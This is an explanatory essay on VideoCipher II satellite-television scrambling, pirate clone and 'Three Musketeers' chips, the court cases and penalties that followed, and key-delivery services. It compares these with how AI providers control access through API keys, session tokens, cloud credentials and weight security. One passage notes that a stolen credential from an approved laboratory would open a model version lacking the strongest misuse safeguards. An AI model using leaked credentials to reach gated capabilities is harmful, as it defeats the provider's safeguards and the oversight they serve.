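# VideoCipher II piracy and the leakage of access to AI models through shared credentials

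## How satellite television scrambling and AI access controls work

VideoCipher II was a scrambling system for satellite television. Most American pay-television channels adopted it, one after another, from January 1986 to stop owners of backyard dishes from watching without paying. It was a form of conditional access, in which the broadcaster sends the same scrambled signal to everyone and only authorised receivers can unscramble it. Viewers needed a descrambler, a box or module in the home that restored the channel. Within a year, pirates were selling altered descramblers. Over time these included clones, which carried the identity of one paying subscriber's unit, and boxes with the "Three Musketeers" chip, which let a descrambler authorised for one channel open all of them.

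Companies that develop large AI models also sell access to something they keep under their own control. Customers reach the models through accounts and secret keys, and thieves and resellers pass some of those keys to people who have no right to use them. Whether access to AI models leaks the way VideoCipher II did depends on what secret each system relies on and where that secret is checked.

### Why the channels scrambled

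HBO, the largest American pay channel, began delivering films to cable operators by satellite in 1975. Home reception followed a year later, according to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce in *Satellite Home Viewers Act of 1988* (1988). Cable operators paid a fee for each of their subscribers, while dish owners paid nothing. The loss was small as long as dishes were rare. The committee estimated that there were 5,000 in 1980, when a complete system could cost as much as $36,000. Heimbach (1983), in *Securing a Satellite Distributed Television Signal*, explained HBO's decision to scramble by citing about 30,000 private systems, with 2,000 more each month and prices under $2,000.

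The number then grew far faster than that. The Los Angeles Times, in *Scramble Is On for Home Dish Owners* (1986), put the number of dishes at 1.3 million in January 1986. A month later, Representative Bill Richardson put it at almost 2 million at a hearing in Santa Fe, which the House Committee on Energy and Commerce published as *Advertising and Marketing Practices in the Satellite Dish Industry* (1986). The discrepancy can't be resolved from licence records, because the Federal Communications Commission had stopped requiring licences for receive-only dishes in 1979.

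It was unclear until 1984 whether satellite dish owners and retailers were breaking the law. Courts had held that watching pay television without permission violated section 605 of the Communications Act of 1934, a secrecy rule that goes back to ship-to-shore telegraphy. *Section 605 of the Communications Act* (Brown and Helland, 1985) recounts that most satellite programmers refused to give dish owners permission on any terms, and that a cable company in Wichita sued a dish retailer for ten million dollars.

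The U.S. Cable Communications Policy Act, which became law on 30 October 1984, allowed individuals to receive satellite cable programming at home if the programmer had not encrypted it and no marketing system existed through which they could obtain authorisation. If such a system existed, viewers had to use it. Brown and Helland call this exemption a "safe harbor" for unscrambled signals. Programmers had a reason to scramble, because the exemption did not cover scrambled channels. Wilful unauthorised reception carried a fine of up to $1,000 or six months in prison, and a first offence for commercial gain carried a fine of up to $25,000 or a year in prison.

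The statutory definition of "encrypt" covers any alteration of the sound, the picture or both to prevent unauthorised receipt. It sets no minimum strength, so a channel could have full legal protection with quite weak scrambling, which VideoCipher II used for half of its signal.

HBO chose the VideoCipher technology over 11 competitors in 1983. Heimbach expected scrambling to begin that December, but HBO and its sister channel Cinemax did not begin scrambling full time until 15 January 1986. A home descrambler cost about $400, and the two channels together cost $19.95 a month, double the usual cable rate reported by the Los Angeles Times. Mark Medress, a vice president of the manufacturer M/A-COM, called the system "impenetrable" and said the company was making 200,000 decoders. A dish owner in the same article predicted that a little black box would soon do the same job for less.

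Sales started slowly. M/A-COM had sold 11,000 descramblers by late May, according to the Los Angeles Times (1986), in a market that the company estimated at 1.5 to 2 million. In September it sold the business to General Instrument, a maker of cable equipment, for $220 million. Sales then picked up, and *VideoCipher Scrambles (and Descrambles) to Success* (Los Angeles Times, 1987) reported 300,000 units shipped in 18 months. By that year more than 50 programming services had selected the system, and Medress (1987) could fairly call it the "de facto standard" in *The VideoCipher II Satellite Television Scrambling System*. As a result, a single weakness, once found, would expose nearly every pay channel on satellite.

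### The design of VideoCipher II

Before VideoCipher II, M/A-COM's Linkabit subsidiary built a more elaborate system for cable companies, now known as VideoCipher I. It cut up the lines of the picture and rearranged them in a constantly changing pattern. Every receiver therefore needed digital memory, which cable operators could afford but households could not. Heller's *New Developments in Satellite Television Scrambling* presented VideoCipher II as the cheaper successor. The new system kept VideoCipher I's digital stereo sound and encryption and moved the electronics onto custom chips.

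VideoCipher II, the home system, economised on protecting the picture. *Satellite Scrambling Rumor* (Emery, 1986), an informal message to an internet discussion group that cites no documents, is the fullest public account of the system from the time of its launch. According to Emery, the system inverted the picture, so that light areas became dark, and removed the synchronising pulses that tell a television set where each line and frame begins. Neither change depended on a key. Emery thought that a few dollars' worth of parts could restore a watchable picture, and was writing to explain a rumour that someone had beaten the system with $12 of components. Emery thought the person had probably recovered the picture without the sound. Three years earlier, Heimbach had listed constant video inversion among the methods that HBO found "totally unacceptable", because anyone with a dish could receive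 the signal and work on it at leisure.

The protection therefore lay in the sound, which the system digitized and encrypted with the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher that the US government had published for general use. DES takes a 56-bit key, which allows 2⁵⁶, or about 72 quadrillion, possible keys. From the key it produces a keystream, a sequence of bits that looks random. The scrambler combines each audio bit with one keystream bit using the exclusive-or operation, which flips the audio bit if the keystream bit is 1 and leaves it unchanged if the keystream bit is 0. A descrambler with the same keystream repeats the operation to recover the sound. Without the keystream, Heimbach wrote of the first VideoCipher, the output resembles white noise.

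The encrypted sound travelled in the gaps left by the missing synchronising pulses. Authorisation messages travelled in the same gaps, which let the operator manage the system remotely. Each descrambler had a unique address, so the operator could send it a message by satellite that no other descrambler would act on. The message contained a 56-bit word, with one bit for each service package. The broadcaster sent a similar 56-bit word, called the programme mask, with each programme.

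*Selective-subscription descrambling*, a 1984 M/A-COM patent application by Gilhousen, Heller and colleagues, gives the rule for comparing a descrambler's authorisation word, *a*, with a programme's mask, *m*. The descrambler unscrambles the programme if *aᵢ* = *mᵢ* = 1 for at least one position *i*. For example, if position 7 stands for a film channel, a subscriber who has paid for the channel has a word with a 1 in that position, and every film on the channel is broadcast with a mask that also has a 1 there.

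A viewer might try changing a 0 to a 1 in the authorisation data. To prevent this, Gilhousen and colleagues mix that data into the keys, so a descrambler using an altered word computes the wrong key and produces noise. The patent does not name VideoCipher II, but its 56-bit words match Emery's description of the product, and it came from the same company shortly before the launch.

General Instrument later ran the authorisation centre for home viewers from its VideoCipher offices in the San Diego area, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Scrambling Over Satellite Dishes Renewed*. The centre knew which addresses it had authorised but could not observe which boxes were unscrambling a channel, because a satellite broadcast runs one way. Heimbach had nevertheless expected unique identities to deal with copying. HBO would trace a clone to its parent unit and deactivate their shared identity,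 which would cut off the parent and its clones together, but someone had to find a clone first.

### How layered keys work

Layered keys avoid the problems of giving all descramblers the same key or giving each one only a private key. A long-lived key inside the device protects a shorter-lived key that many devices share, which in turn protects keys that last for a programme or for a fraction of a second. A single key for all descramblers would be simple to run, but one leak would open every channel until the operator replaced the key in every box. If each descrambler had only a private key, the broadcaster would have to send every subscriber a separately encrypted copy of each programme.

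The clearest description from the makers is a Linkabit patent application filed in 1983 by Gilhousen, Newby and Moerder, *Signal encryption and distribution system for controlling scrambling and selective remote descrambling*. Their example scrambles the picture digitally, as VideoCipher II did not, so it documents the family of systems rather than the home product itself. The layers are these:

1. Each descrambler holds a device key, *U*, that no other unit has. The broadcaster's computer keeps a list of all the device keys.
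2. Subscribers with the same grade of service share a category key, *C*. The broadcaster encrypts *C* separately under the device key of each paying subscriber and addresses each result to the right unit. *C* changes from time to time, for instance weekly.
3. Each channel has a channel key, *K*, for a given block of time. The broadcaster encrypts it under *C*, once for the whole category.
4. Scrambler and descrambler both compute a working key, *W*, by encrypting a running count of television frames under *K*. They do this every four frames, or 7.5 times a second.
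5. Encrypting the frame count again, this time under *W*, yields the keystream.

Let E_X(Y) stand for the DES encryption of Y under key X, and *n* for the frame count. The satellite carries E_U(C), E_C(K) and *n*. The descrambler decrypts *C* and then *K*, computes W = E_K(n) and then the keystream S = E_W(n), and combines S with the scrambled bits. (The inventors also mix address bits into *C* and *K* before encrypting them, which the formulas leave out.)

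Layering the keys greatly reduces the data the broadcaster must send. Sending a fresh 64-bit encrypted key to each of a million descramblers 7.5 times a second would take 480 million bits a second, far more than the gaps in a television signal could carry. In the layered scheme, the fastest-changing key requires no transmission beyond the frame count, and only the category key needs a separate message for every subscriber. The broadcaster can also easily disconnect a household that has stopped paying by leaving its address out of the next round of category keys, after which its descrambler cannot decrypt anything below that layer.

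Emery describes a similar ladder of keys for VideoCipher II. Each box's own key protects a service key that changes about once a month. The service key protects a key for the particular show, which protects a further key, which in turn protects the audio keys that the satellite delivers every few frames. The details differ from those in the 1983 patent, mainly in that the box receives its fastest-changing keys instead of computing them. Emery is the only source for the ladder in the finished product, so the number of steps is less certain than the principle that each key protects the next.

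All of this depends on the device key staying secret. Gilhousen and colleagues proposed storing the information behind it in the internal memory of a microprocessor whose architecture prevents anyone from reading that memory from outside. They argued that without the contents of that memory, a skilled attacker would fail even with a working descrambler and a full set of drawings. Emery reports that VideoCipher II took the same approach, using one large chip that did all the decrypting and never put a key on its external pins.

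The makers also considered that someone might steal the broadcaster's list of keys. According to Emery, each box held several device keys so that the operator could switch to another set if this happened. A later Canadian patent, *Reproduction of Secure Keys by Using Distributed Key Generation Data*, explains that anyone who knew the keys could alter a genuine authorisation message, re-encrypt it and have the descrambler accept it. The patent's remedy is meant to limit an attacker to compromising the hardware or obtaining the basic keys fixed inside it.

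However, the hardware was in the customer's home, and keys taken from it could be used without breaking DES. Someone who copied a device key and address into other boxes would have units that responded to every message meant for the original, including those carrying new category or service keys. Someone who extracted a shared key from further down the key ladder could pass it to owners of altered boxes, where it would work until the key next changed. Every authorised unit in a group holds the same shared key, so a leaked copy does not show which box it came from.

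### How providers control access to AI models

A satellite channel broadcasts its programmes in scrambled form to anyone with a dish. The developer of a closed AI model instead runs the model on servers in a data centre. Customers send questions or tasks over the internet, and the servers send back answers. Customers never receive the model weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

Customers receive an account. A chatbot user logs in with a password or through another company's login service, and the server then issues a session token, a temporary secret that the browser or app stores and sends with each later request so that the user does not have to log in again for every message. Because the token works for whoever holds it, a thief who copies a live one from a computer may not need the password.

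Programs usually identify themselves with an API key, a long secret string. A software company that wants to build on a model creates a key, and its program sends the key with every request. The provider's server looks up the key's account and checks that the key is still valid, that the account may use the requested model, and that it has not exceeded its limits on speed or spending. The provider then runs the model and charges the account for the amount of text that went in and came out. The customer has to store the key where the program can read it, often in a configuration file or a cloud server's settings, and may give copies to several employees and contractors.

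AI access controls favour the provider more than VideoCipher II did, because the provider checks the key on its own server at every request. It can therefore cancel a key within moments, and it has a record of how much each key is used, at what hours and from which network addresses. Use of a shared key also adds to a bill, whereas a cloned descrambler required no extra transmission from HBO. But the server checks only that the sender has a valid key, not who the sender is, so a thief's request looks at first like any other request from that customer.

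Many businesses instead get models through cloud platforms such as those of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which rent out computing power, storage and access to models from several developers. The cloud company acts as an intermediary between the developer and the user. It checks the customer's cloud credentials, which replace the API key, and sends the bill. These credentials can give broader access than a developer's own key, because the same login may also open databases and servers.

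Providers also restrict access according to who the customer is. OpenAI and Anthropic publish lists of countries where they offer their services, and mainland China is on neither. Since September 2025, Anthropic has also refused companies whose majority owners are based in an excluded country, wherever the companies operate. To enforce these rules, a provider can check a customer's network address, telephone number, payment card and corporate records. All of these are indirect evidence of where the customer is, and an intermediary in a permitted country can supply acceptable ones for a customer elsewhere.

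Some models are open only to approved organisations. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) describes a current example, in which two products share one underlying model. Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos. Much as with VideoCipher II's authorisation word, an entry in the customer's record determines which product the customer can reach. If that entry is the only thing guarding Mythos, a stolen credential from an approved laboratory is worth more than one from an ordinary subscriber, because it also opens the version without the strongest safeguards.

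Account checks cannot control who uses a model once its weights have leaked. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Running it requires expensive specialised hardware but no account or permission, and the developer cannot see or stop this use. Developers of closed models therefore keep the weights on their own servers or those of contracted cloud companies, and restrict which employees and programs can read the files. Other developers publish their weights and give up this form of control.

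| System | Where the secret sits | Who checks it | What it opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| VideoCipher II | In a chip inside each descrambler, with a matching list at the broadcaster's end | The descrambler, in the viewer's home | The channels in the latest authorisation message |
| AI chat account | Password with the user, session token in the browser or app | The provider's server, at each request | The chat service, within the limits of the plan |
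| API key | In the customer's programs and settings | The provider's server, at each request | The models that the account may use, at the account's expense |
| Cloud credential | On the customer's computers and cloud servers | The cloud company's servers | Hosted models, and often the customer's other cloud services |
| Model weights | On servers of the developer or its cloud partners | Nobody, once a copy has left those servers | The whole model, for anyone with suitable hardware |

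## Court and government records of altered descramblers

VideoCipher II stored its secrets in a chip inside each viewer's box, and by the end of 1986 pirates were selling replacements for that chip. Much of the public evidence about their trade comes from court cases that began in 1987 and from a House committee that published estimates in 1988. The judges had testimony, altered boxes and, in one case, transcripts of the sellers advertising on television. The committee relied mainly on the industry that was losing money to piracy for its estimates of the size of the problem.

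### How pirates reused a paid subscription

*Cable/Home Communication Corporation v. Network Productions, Inc.* (1990), a decision of the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama, describes the two main techniques. HBO, Showtime, M/A-COM and its licensee Cable/Home had sued Shaun Kenny, a television producer who promoted and sold chips, and several of his associates.

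The operator addressed its authorisation messages to a unit's identity, so every clone of a subscriber's unit received whatever the subscriber had bought. Kenny told viewers that the identity could be copied into as many as a million other boxes while only the original had a paid subscription. That was a sales pitch, but nothing in the broadcast limited the clones to a smaller number. In *United States of America v. Duane Dale Davis* (1992), the Eighth Circuit explained that the satellite could not determine whether several units shared an address.

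The owner of a Three Musketeers chip paid for one service, usually the cheapest, and the chip descrambled all the others. The name comes from the musketeers' motto, "all for one and one for all".

Both techniques abused a valid subscription, so somebody had to keep paying for at least one service. The owner of a clone did not appear in the operator's accounts, while the owner of a Three Musketeers chip appeared as an ordinary customer who subscribed to only one channel.

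Suppose 100 households each want ten pay channels. If they all paid for every channel, they would buy 1,000 subscriptions. With clones, one household buys all ten channels and the other 99 buy nothing, so the operator sells ten subscriptions. With Three Musketeers chips, each household buys one channel, so the operator sells 100.

A dealer could also combine the two, so that a subscription to one channel served all 100 households. Jack Lande did this in Montana, according to the Ninth Circuit's *United States of America v. Jack Lande* (1992). Lande copied a subscriber's electronic address onto blank chips, installed them in other descramblers, and added another chip that opened every channel. He sold the altered descramblers to people without subscriptions. He pleaded guilty to numerous charges and received 35 months in prison.

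The replacement chips ran slightly altered copies of M/A-COM's own control software. The judges in the Cable/Home case reported that four chips copied 86%, 93%, 94% and 98% of the original program. The 93% copy was a Three Musketeers chip, so changing about 7% of the program was enough to let someone who paid for one channel watch all of them. The judges described what the chip did, but not how its maker bypassed the kind of safeguard against altered authorisation data that M/A-COM had described in its patent application. Still, the chip's effect implies that a box with valid authorisation for one service already had what it needed to unscramble the rest.

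This is strong evidence of how the chips behaved and what the sellers intended. The trial court decided the Cable/Home case without a trial because the important facts were undisputed. Many of those facts came from Kenny's own broadcasts and sworn testimony.

### The trade in chips

Kenny produced *Boresight News*, a weekly satellite programme for dish dealers and owners in the United States, Canada, Mexico and the Caribbean. He believed the channels charged dish owners too much compared with cable subscribers. He said he publicised the chips to prompt legislation on fair prices and to show that VideoCipher II was a poor investment.

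His only income in 1986, about $17,000, came from a kit that restored the picture but not the sound. He also promoted a second picture-only product, a chip for showrooms that put a black box in the middle of the screen where a dealer could display a message. For $39 he would fit a socket that let customers swap chips easily. If a customer later had to return the circuit board to M/A-COM, he offered to put the original chip back first.

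Kenny recognised that a chip for both picture and sound would be worth more, since VideoCipher II encrypted only the sound. Around May 1986 he learned of a group of enthusiasts trying to break the system as an academic exercise. He raised money and equipment for them on *Boresight News*, and sent $1,250 to one member and $900 to another, both of whom later sold chips.

On 4 December 1986, less than eleven months after HBO began scrambling full time, Kenny and his colleagues demonstrated three chips that restored the sound. Two were Three Musketeers chips and one was a clone. Kenny had sent the two chip makers $2,150. That was probably only part of what the work cost, but it was tiny compared with the roughly $100 million that VideoCipher II brought in each year.

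Kenny told viewers to expect to pay $250 to $400 for a chip, on top of $400 for the descrambler. HBO and Cinemax together cost $19.95 a month at launch, so a buyer who would otherwise have subscribed to both recovered the price of the chip in 13 to 20 months. The owner of a Three Musketeers chip took somewhat longer, because that chip still required one subscription. When one chip maker planned to charge less, Kenny told him he could no longer advertise on *Boresight News*. The maker later testified that he took this as a "commercial threat".

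The presenters repeatedly told their audience that the chips were illegal. Bob Cooper, a commentator on the programme who published a satellite newsletter, advised viewers to buy from companies outside the United States, and Kenny endorsed two Canadian products.

In January 1987 Cooper took the business abroad by holding a "Descrambling Summit" in the Turks and Caicos Islands. About 300 people attended over three sessions and paid $1,500 each, or roughly $450,000 in all. The fee covered flights from Fort Lauderdale, accommodation and four chips with an advertised street value of $1,400. The organisers promised to teach the audience how to make money from chips, and according to a newsletter advertisement, suppliers would be there to set up distribution. A Canadian lawyer warned that it would be very hard to profit from the technology without risking serious legal consequences. Customs officers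 then seized chips from people returning from the second session.

HBO and the other companies sued in Florida and obtained a preliminary injunction in June 1987, but Kenny went on promoting chips, including some from a Mexican supplier. He argued that the First Amendment protected his programme as news and commentary, and that any copying of the software was fair use. The Eleventh Circuit rejected both defences. The court held that Kenny was advertising an illegal product, and that warning viewers that it was illegal did not help him while he was telling them where to buy it. He also argued that picture-only devices fell outside the Communications Act. The court disagreed because the Act's definition of "encrypt" covers the picture as well as the sound.

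The trial court ordered Kenny, his company and Cooper to pay $20,000 in damages, and Kenny and his company to pay another $110,000. Legal fees and costs came to $451,789.06, about three and a half times the total damages. The companies had asked for statutory damages because the defendants did not produce the documents needed to calculate their profits. As a result, the case gives no total for the number of chips sold, though it has unusually good evidence of how people sold them.

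### Estimates of the number of pirated boxes

In July 1988, the FCC warned 19 electronics firms to stop selling equipment for illegal descrambling. An FCC spokesman estimated that 300,000 to 600,000 illegal descramblers were in use, according to the Los Angeles Times article *19 Firms Told Not to Sell Illegal Descramblers* (1988).

In September, the House Committee on Energy and Commerce reported a narrower estimate from the Satellite Broadcasting and Communications Association, a trade body. The association put the number of pirated boxes at 350,000 to 400,000 and untampered ones at about 400,000. On those figures, pirates had altered 47% to 50% of all boxes.

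Later in the same report, the committee estimated, without naming its source, that black-market chips had compromised more than a third of the one million VideoCipher descramblers General Instrument had sold. The number of altered boxes is similar to that in the earlier estimate, but the share is lower because the total includes 200,000 to 250,000 more boxes. The extra boxes may have been in shops or out of use, but the committee did not reconcile the two figures.

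The trade association also told Congress that about 500,000 households subscribed to television networks or "superstations", local stations that satellite companies distributed nationally. That is about 100,000 more than the number of unaltered boxes. The two figures may come from different dates, but some subscribers probably had altered boxes, since a Three Musketeers chip required its owner to keep paying for one service. If so, the industry was losing only part of what those households would otherwise have spent.

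The committee said piracy was costing programmers tens of millions of dollars. If the owners of 350,000 pirated boxes had all bought HBO and Cinemax at the launch price, they would have paid about $84 million a year, so the committee's figure is plausible in size. The true loss was unknown because it depended on how many owners would have subscribed if they had been unable to buy a chip.

Nobody could count the altered boxes directly, because they sent nothing back to the operator. The association's members had a reason to present piracy as a large problem, because they stood to gain from the heavier penalties that Congress was considering. The FCC's estimate is broadly consistent with the association's, but the spokesman gave no method in the newspaper report, and the agency may have relied on industry figures too. The safest conclusion is that pirates had altered several hundred thousand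 boxes, since "nearly half" is the industry's own estimate.

The evidence about dealers' profits also came from an interested party, a satellite dish dealer who told Congress that competitors made an average of $1,000 or more on each altered descrambler. They could then sell the rest of the equipment at cost, which an honest dealer could not match. A profit of $1,000 is well above the $250 to $400 that Kenny quoted for a chip, so a dealer earning it must have charged far more than the parts cost, perhaps as part of a complete dish system. In the Eleventh Circuit's *United States of America v. Bennie Dean Herring* (1993), the judges noted that an Alabama business sold both altered and unaltered descramblers and charged significantly more for the altered ones, which supports the dealer's general point but not the amount.

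The owner of one Virginia company on the FCC's list denied doing anything illegal. He told the Los Angeles Times that he did not sell descramblers and only sold or repaired equipment that people could use to make them, and he asked whether he was responsible for what customers did with the parts. Congress addressed this kind of argument that same year by making it a crime to sell equipment that the seller had reason to know was mainly useful for piracy.

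### The penalties of 1988

The FCC had recommended higher penalties, and the House Committee on Energy and Commerce added them to a bill on satellite copyright. The House passed the bill on 5 October 1988, as the Congressional Record's *Satellite Home Viewer Act of 1988* (1988) shows. The changes were to take effect on 1 January 1989.

| Offence or claim | Before 1989 | Under the 1988 bill |
|---|---|---|
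| Wilful unauthorised reception | Up to $1,000 or six months in prison | Up to $2,000 or six months |
| First offence for commercial gain | Up to $25,000 or one year | Up to $50,000 or two years |
| Making, altering or selling a piracy device | Same penalties as for unauthorised reception | Up to $500,000 or five years for each device |
| Ordinary statutory damages in a civil suit over such a device | $250 to $10,000 for each violation | $10,000 to $100,000 for each device |

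A court could impose both the fine and the prison term. Congress barely changed the penalty for viewers but steeply raised the penalties for dealers, mainly by treating each device as a separate violation. Kenny and his associates paid $130,000 in damages for a business that included several products and a conference for 300 people, an amount that would have been the minimum for 13 devices under the new scale.

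The bill also gave distributors of satellite programming the right to sue over intercepted signals, and lawful makers and sellers of descrambling equipment the right to sue people who dealt in piracy devices. An honest dealer who lost business to a competitor selling altered boxes no longer had to wait for HBO or a federal prosecutor to act.

### The dispute over the wiretap law

The new penalties did not apply to boxes that dealers sold before 1989. For a first offence before then, the Communications Act allowed at most a year in prison. The federal wiretap law allowed up to five years, and Congress had extended it in 1986 to cover "electronic communications" as well as telephone calls and conversations. Prosecutors began to charge dealers under both laws, and sometimes under the wiretap law alone.

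The Seventh Circuit remarked in *United States v. Shriver* (1992) that nobody doubted that selling altered descramblers violated the Communications Act. Appeals courts disagreed only about the wiretap law, mainly section 2512, which prohibits devices whose design makes them "primarily useful" for the "surreptitious interception" of communications. The section seems to describe devices like hidden microphones, and the judges had to decide whether it also covered a descrambler that anyone could buy legally before a dealer altered it.

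The Tenth Circuit held in *McNutt* in 1990 that the federal wiretap law applied to cloned descramblers. The Sixth Circuit summarised the reasoning in *U.S. v. One Macom Video Cipher II, SN A6J050073*, in which the formal defendant was a descrambler. Satellite television is an electronic communication because it carries images and sounds by radio waves. A cloned descrambler intercepts that communication, and the interception is surreptitious because the programmers do not know about it.

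Two other courts took the opposite view in 1991. One case began at a satellite shop in Brundidge, Alabama, where customs agents and informants recorded people offering altered descramblers in December 1987. The agents raided the shop on 23 December. The first appeal judgment, *United States v. Herring* (1991), recounts that an informant contacted one of the defendants again the following June and bought another altered box in a nearby town. A three-judge panel of the Eleventh Circuit reversed the convictions. This left the defendants with no convictions because prosecutors had charged them only under the wiretap law, even though both sides agreed that the conduct violated the Communications Act.

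In *U.S. v. Hux*, decided in July 1991, the Eighth Circuit also held by two votes to one that section 2512 did not cover an altered descrambler. The defendant, Austin Jerry Hux, traded as Fireball Electronics.

The first of the dealers' two arguments was that an altered descrambler still did everything lawful that a normal one did. It could unscramble "soft scrambled" channels, which any VideoCipher II box could open without a subscription. According to the Herring panel, these channels made up 90% of satellite television signals. The dealers also relied on an earlier case about a man who had clipped an ordinary amplifier to a telephone line during a burglary. The judges had held that using an everyday device secretly does not change what it is primarily useful for.

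The second part concerned what Congress had intended. A Senate report on the 1986 law said that the Communications Act would continue to "exclusively" govern the private viewing of satellite cable programming. The two laws also carried different penalties, and the Herring panel doubted that Congress had meant the laws to overlap.

The Ninth Circuit answered the second part when it upheld Lande's conviction. The wiretap law exempts unencrypted satellite programmes, and this exemption would serve no purpose if the law didn't cover satellite television at all. The judges therefore read the Senate report as referring only to unencrypted programmes. They also quoted sponsors of the law in both chambers, who had said just before the votes that its penalties would be in addition to those in the Communications Act. The Senate report is hard to reconcile with this reading, but the wording of the exemption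 and the sponsors' statements together are stronger evidence for it.

Duane Davis had been selling altered boxes since 1987, directly and through subdealers, and 13 of his customers and subdealers testified at his trial. In his case, the Eighth Circuit pointed to the disadvantages of owning an altered box. The chips changed the box's address, so the owner could not add or drop a channel without exposing the alteration. The owner also could not send the box for repair, because a technician would see the broken seal. Someone who wanted only the lawful functions would have been better off with a normal box. In the final Herring judgment, the Eleventh Circuit also considered price, reasoning that customers paid more for an altered box because of the one thing it added, pay television without a subscription.

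The Ninth Circuit did not decide whether section 2512 would cover a box that was only a clone. Lande's boxes were clones that also contained a chip to open every channel, which made their design different from that of a lawful box. A box that was only a clone might do just what the subscriber's own unit did, and its only fault would be using someone else's identity. *McNutt* had already applied the section to cloned descramblers. The Fifth Circuit did the same in *United States of America v. Charles Leslie Harrell* (1993) for boxes with a chip that carried a paying customer's address.

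The disagreement ended in the prosecutors' favour without a Supreme Court ruling. In October 1992 the full Eighth Circuit upheld Davis's convictions and overruled *Hux* on this point, with three judges dissenting. In 1993 the full Eleventh Circuit replaced its panel's decision in the Alabama case and affirmed the convictions. It noted that virtually every other appeals court that had considered the question had reached the same conclusions. By then the Supreme Court had declined to hear appeals from several convicted dealers, including Lande.

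Sentences still varied widely. Charles Harrell altered boxes for an undercover agent of the Motion Picture Association in Mississippi in November and December 1990, almost two years after the heavier penalties were due to take effect. His chips cost about $300, within the range that Kenny had quoted four years earlier. A jury convicted him under both laws. He received three years' probation, four months in a halfway house and a $3,000 fine, compared with 35 months in prison for Lande.

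## Accounts of key delivery and the replacement of VideoCipher II

At first, dealers in altered descramblers charged each customer once. Jan Manzer, who traded as "V.C. Hacker" in Hot Springs, Arkansas, from August 1987, sold cloned chips and disks that other dealers could use to make more. In April 1988 an investigator working for General Instrument answered one of Manzer's advertisements and paid $525 each for five altered boxes. In May the investigator delivered 70 more boxes and got them back the next day, and the FBI searched the business a few hours later. In *U.S. v. Manzer*, Judge Gibson (1995) upheld the convictions. Manzer's sentence was 46 months in prison and $2.7 million in restitution.

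After a sale like this, the customer no longer needed the dealer, because the clone received new keys by satellite until the operator cut off its address. General Instrument and the channels could not recall the chips, but they could change the satellite transmissions.

### Faster key changes and the sale of keys

An electronic countermeasure is a change to the broadcast signal or its keys meant to disable altered descramblers. The operator can deactivate an address that clones share. It can also exploit small differences between the manufacturer's software and a pirate's modified copy by sending a message that only the original handles correctly, if it can find one.

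Wikipedia's *Videocipher* is the main source for how the contest developed. By its account, altered boxes faced constant countermeasures in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Programmers then began changing the top-level keys almost daily instead of monthly. Sellers responded with key-delivery services, which supplied the current keys to owners of altered boxes. Some keys went out by fax. Customers could also fit a modem that automatically downloaded the keys from a bulletin board, a computer that callers reached by phone.

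Because subscribers shared these keys, one paid-up box could supply many altered ones. An altered box no longer needed an address that the operator recognised, so the operator could not stop it by cutting off cloned addresses. However, the customer had to get a new key each time the keys changed.

The effect of changing the key more often depends on how quickly the new key arrives. If *T* is the time between changes and *d* is the delay in delivery, an altered box works for a fraction 1 − *d*/*T* of the time, or not at all if *d* is longer than *T*. Suppose a customer gets each key by fax and enters it six hours after the change. With a 30-day key, the box works more than 99% of the time. With a daily key, it works 75% of the time, and the customer has to enter a new key every day. If a modem fetches the daily key within ten minutes, the box again works more than 99% of the time. Daily changes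 would therefore have made delivery by hand unattractive but done little against automatic delivery.

Key changes also turned a one-time sale into a continuing service. A chip that needed 12 or 365 new keys a year was of little use without a supplier, so the seller could charge for as long as the customer wanted to watch. The seller also took on some of HBO's problems, since a customer could pass the day's key to a neighbour. A continuing service was probably also easier to investigate. Manzer had used several aliases and a Little Rock address while working in Hot Springs, but a bulletin board needed a telephone number that customers could keep calling.

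Changing keys more often also meant more work for the operator if each subscriber needed a separate message, as in the layered design described earlier. For 500,000 subscribers, a monthly change takes 500,000 messages a month and a daily change takes about 15 million.

The evidence for key delivery is much weaker than the evidence for cloning. Wikipedia's account of the services cites no document and may rest on the memories of people who took part. It does fit Emery's 1986 description of a service key that changed about once a month. It also has some contemporary support from *Re: Tech*, a message to the Cypherpunks mailing list on cryptography and privacy, in which Robichaux (1994) mentioned that people were still using master keys.

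Court records from the period describe the older trade. Judge Garza (1993), in *United States of America versus Charles Leslie Harrell*, wrote that the altered chip allowed "unlimited viewing of unpaid signals", and did not mention later deliveries of keys. The Eighth Circuit's *U.S. v. Davis* (1992) named cloning and the Three Musketeers method as the two common forms of piracy. The two cases are only weak evidence against key delivery, because the dealers in both may have made their sales before near-daily key changes began. Key-delivery services very probably existed, but there are no reliable figures for their prices or customer numbers.

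### A replacement announced for 1989

General Instrument had already planned a more thorough remedy. In September 1988 the House Committee on Energy and Commerce reported that the company would introduce a new system, VideoCipher II Plus, in June 1989. Viewers would have to insert a card into their receiver to unscramble anything. The company also planned to monitor distribution of descramblers more closely.

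The committee's bill required the Federal Communications Commission to study whether satellite television needed a universal encryption standard. The commission was to consider whether a standard would prevent future piracy and how much consumers had already spent on equipment. That spending was a serious obstacle to any replacement, because a channel that switched to a new system would cut off every paying customer who still had an old box.

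VideoCipher II was still the current home system when the Los Angeles Times visited the company's authorisation centre in June 1989. That month, General Instrument extended a programme that let owners of altered boxes replace them with legitimate ones at a reasonable price. The switch to the new system took place in 1992 and 1993, at least three years after the date in the House report.

Piracy continued after VideoCipher II Plus launched partly because launching a new box and abandoning the old one are separate steps. Robichaux recalled that for a while programmers transmitted authorisation data for both VideoCipher II and VideoCipher II Plus. Until that ended, giving a subscriber a new box did little for the channel's security, because pirates could keep using the old data, and piracy would fall only when programmers stopped sending it.

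Some subscribers probably had the new boxes well before 1992. The trade association counted about 400,000 untampered boxes in 1988, and the Los Angeles Times reported in 1989 that the number of homes with descramblers was growing by about 15,000 a month. But when General Instrument offered free replacements to its legitimate VideoCipher II users in January 1992, it expected to supply only about 250,000. Either many customers already owned a later model or the earlier counts were too high.

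Robichaux wrote that VideoCipher II and VideoCipher II Plus both used DES, and that pirates had exploited flaws in the design and implementation of VideoCipher II. VideoCipher II Plus had fewer of these flaws and did not need a new cipher. It scrambled the picture in the same way, so an old box could still restore the picture, sometimes with a flicker, but not the sound. According to Wikipedia, some households with both cable and a dish took the sound from the cable and the picture from the satellite.

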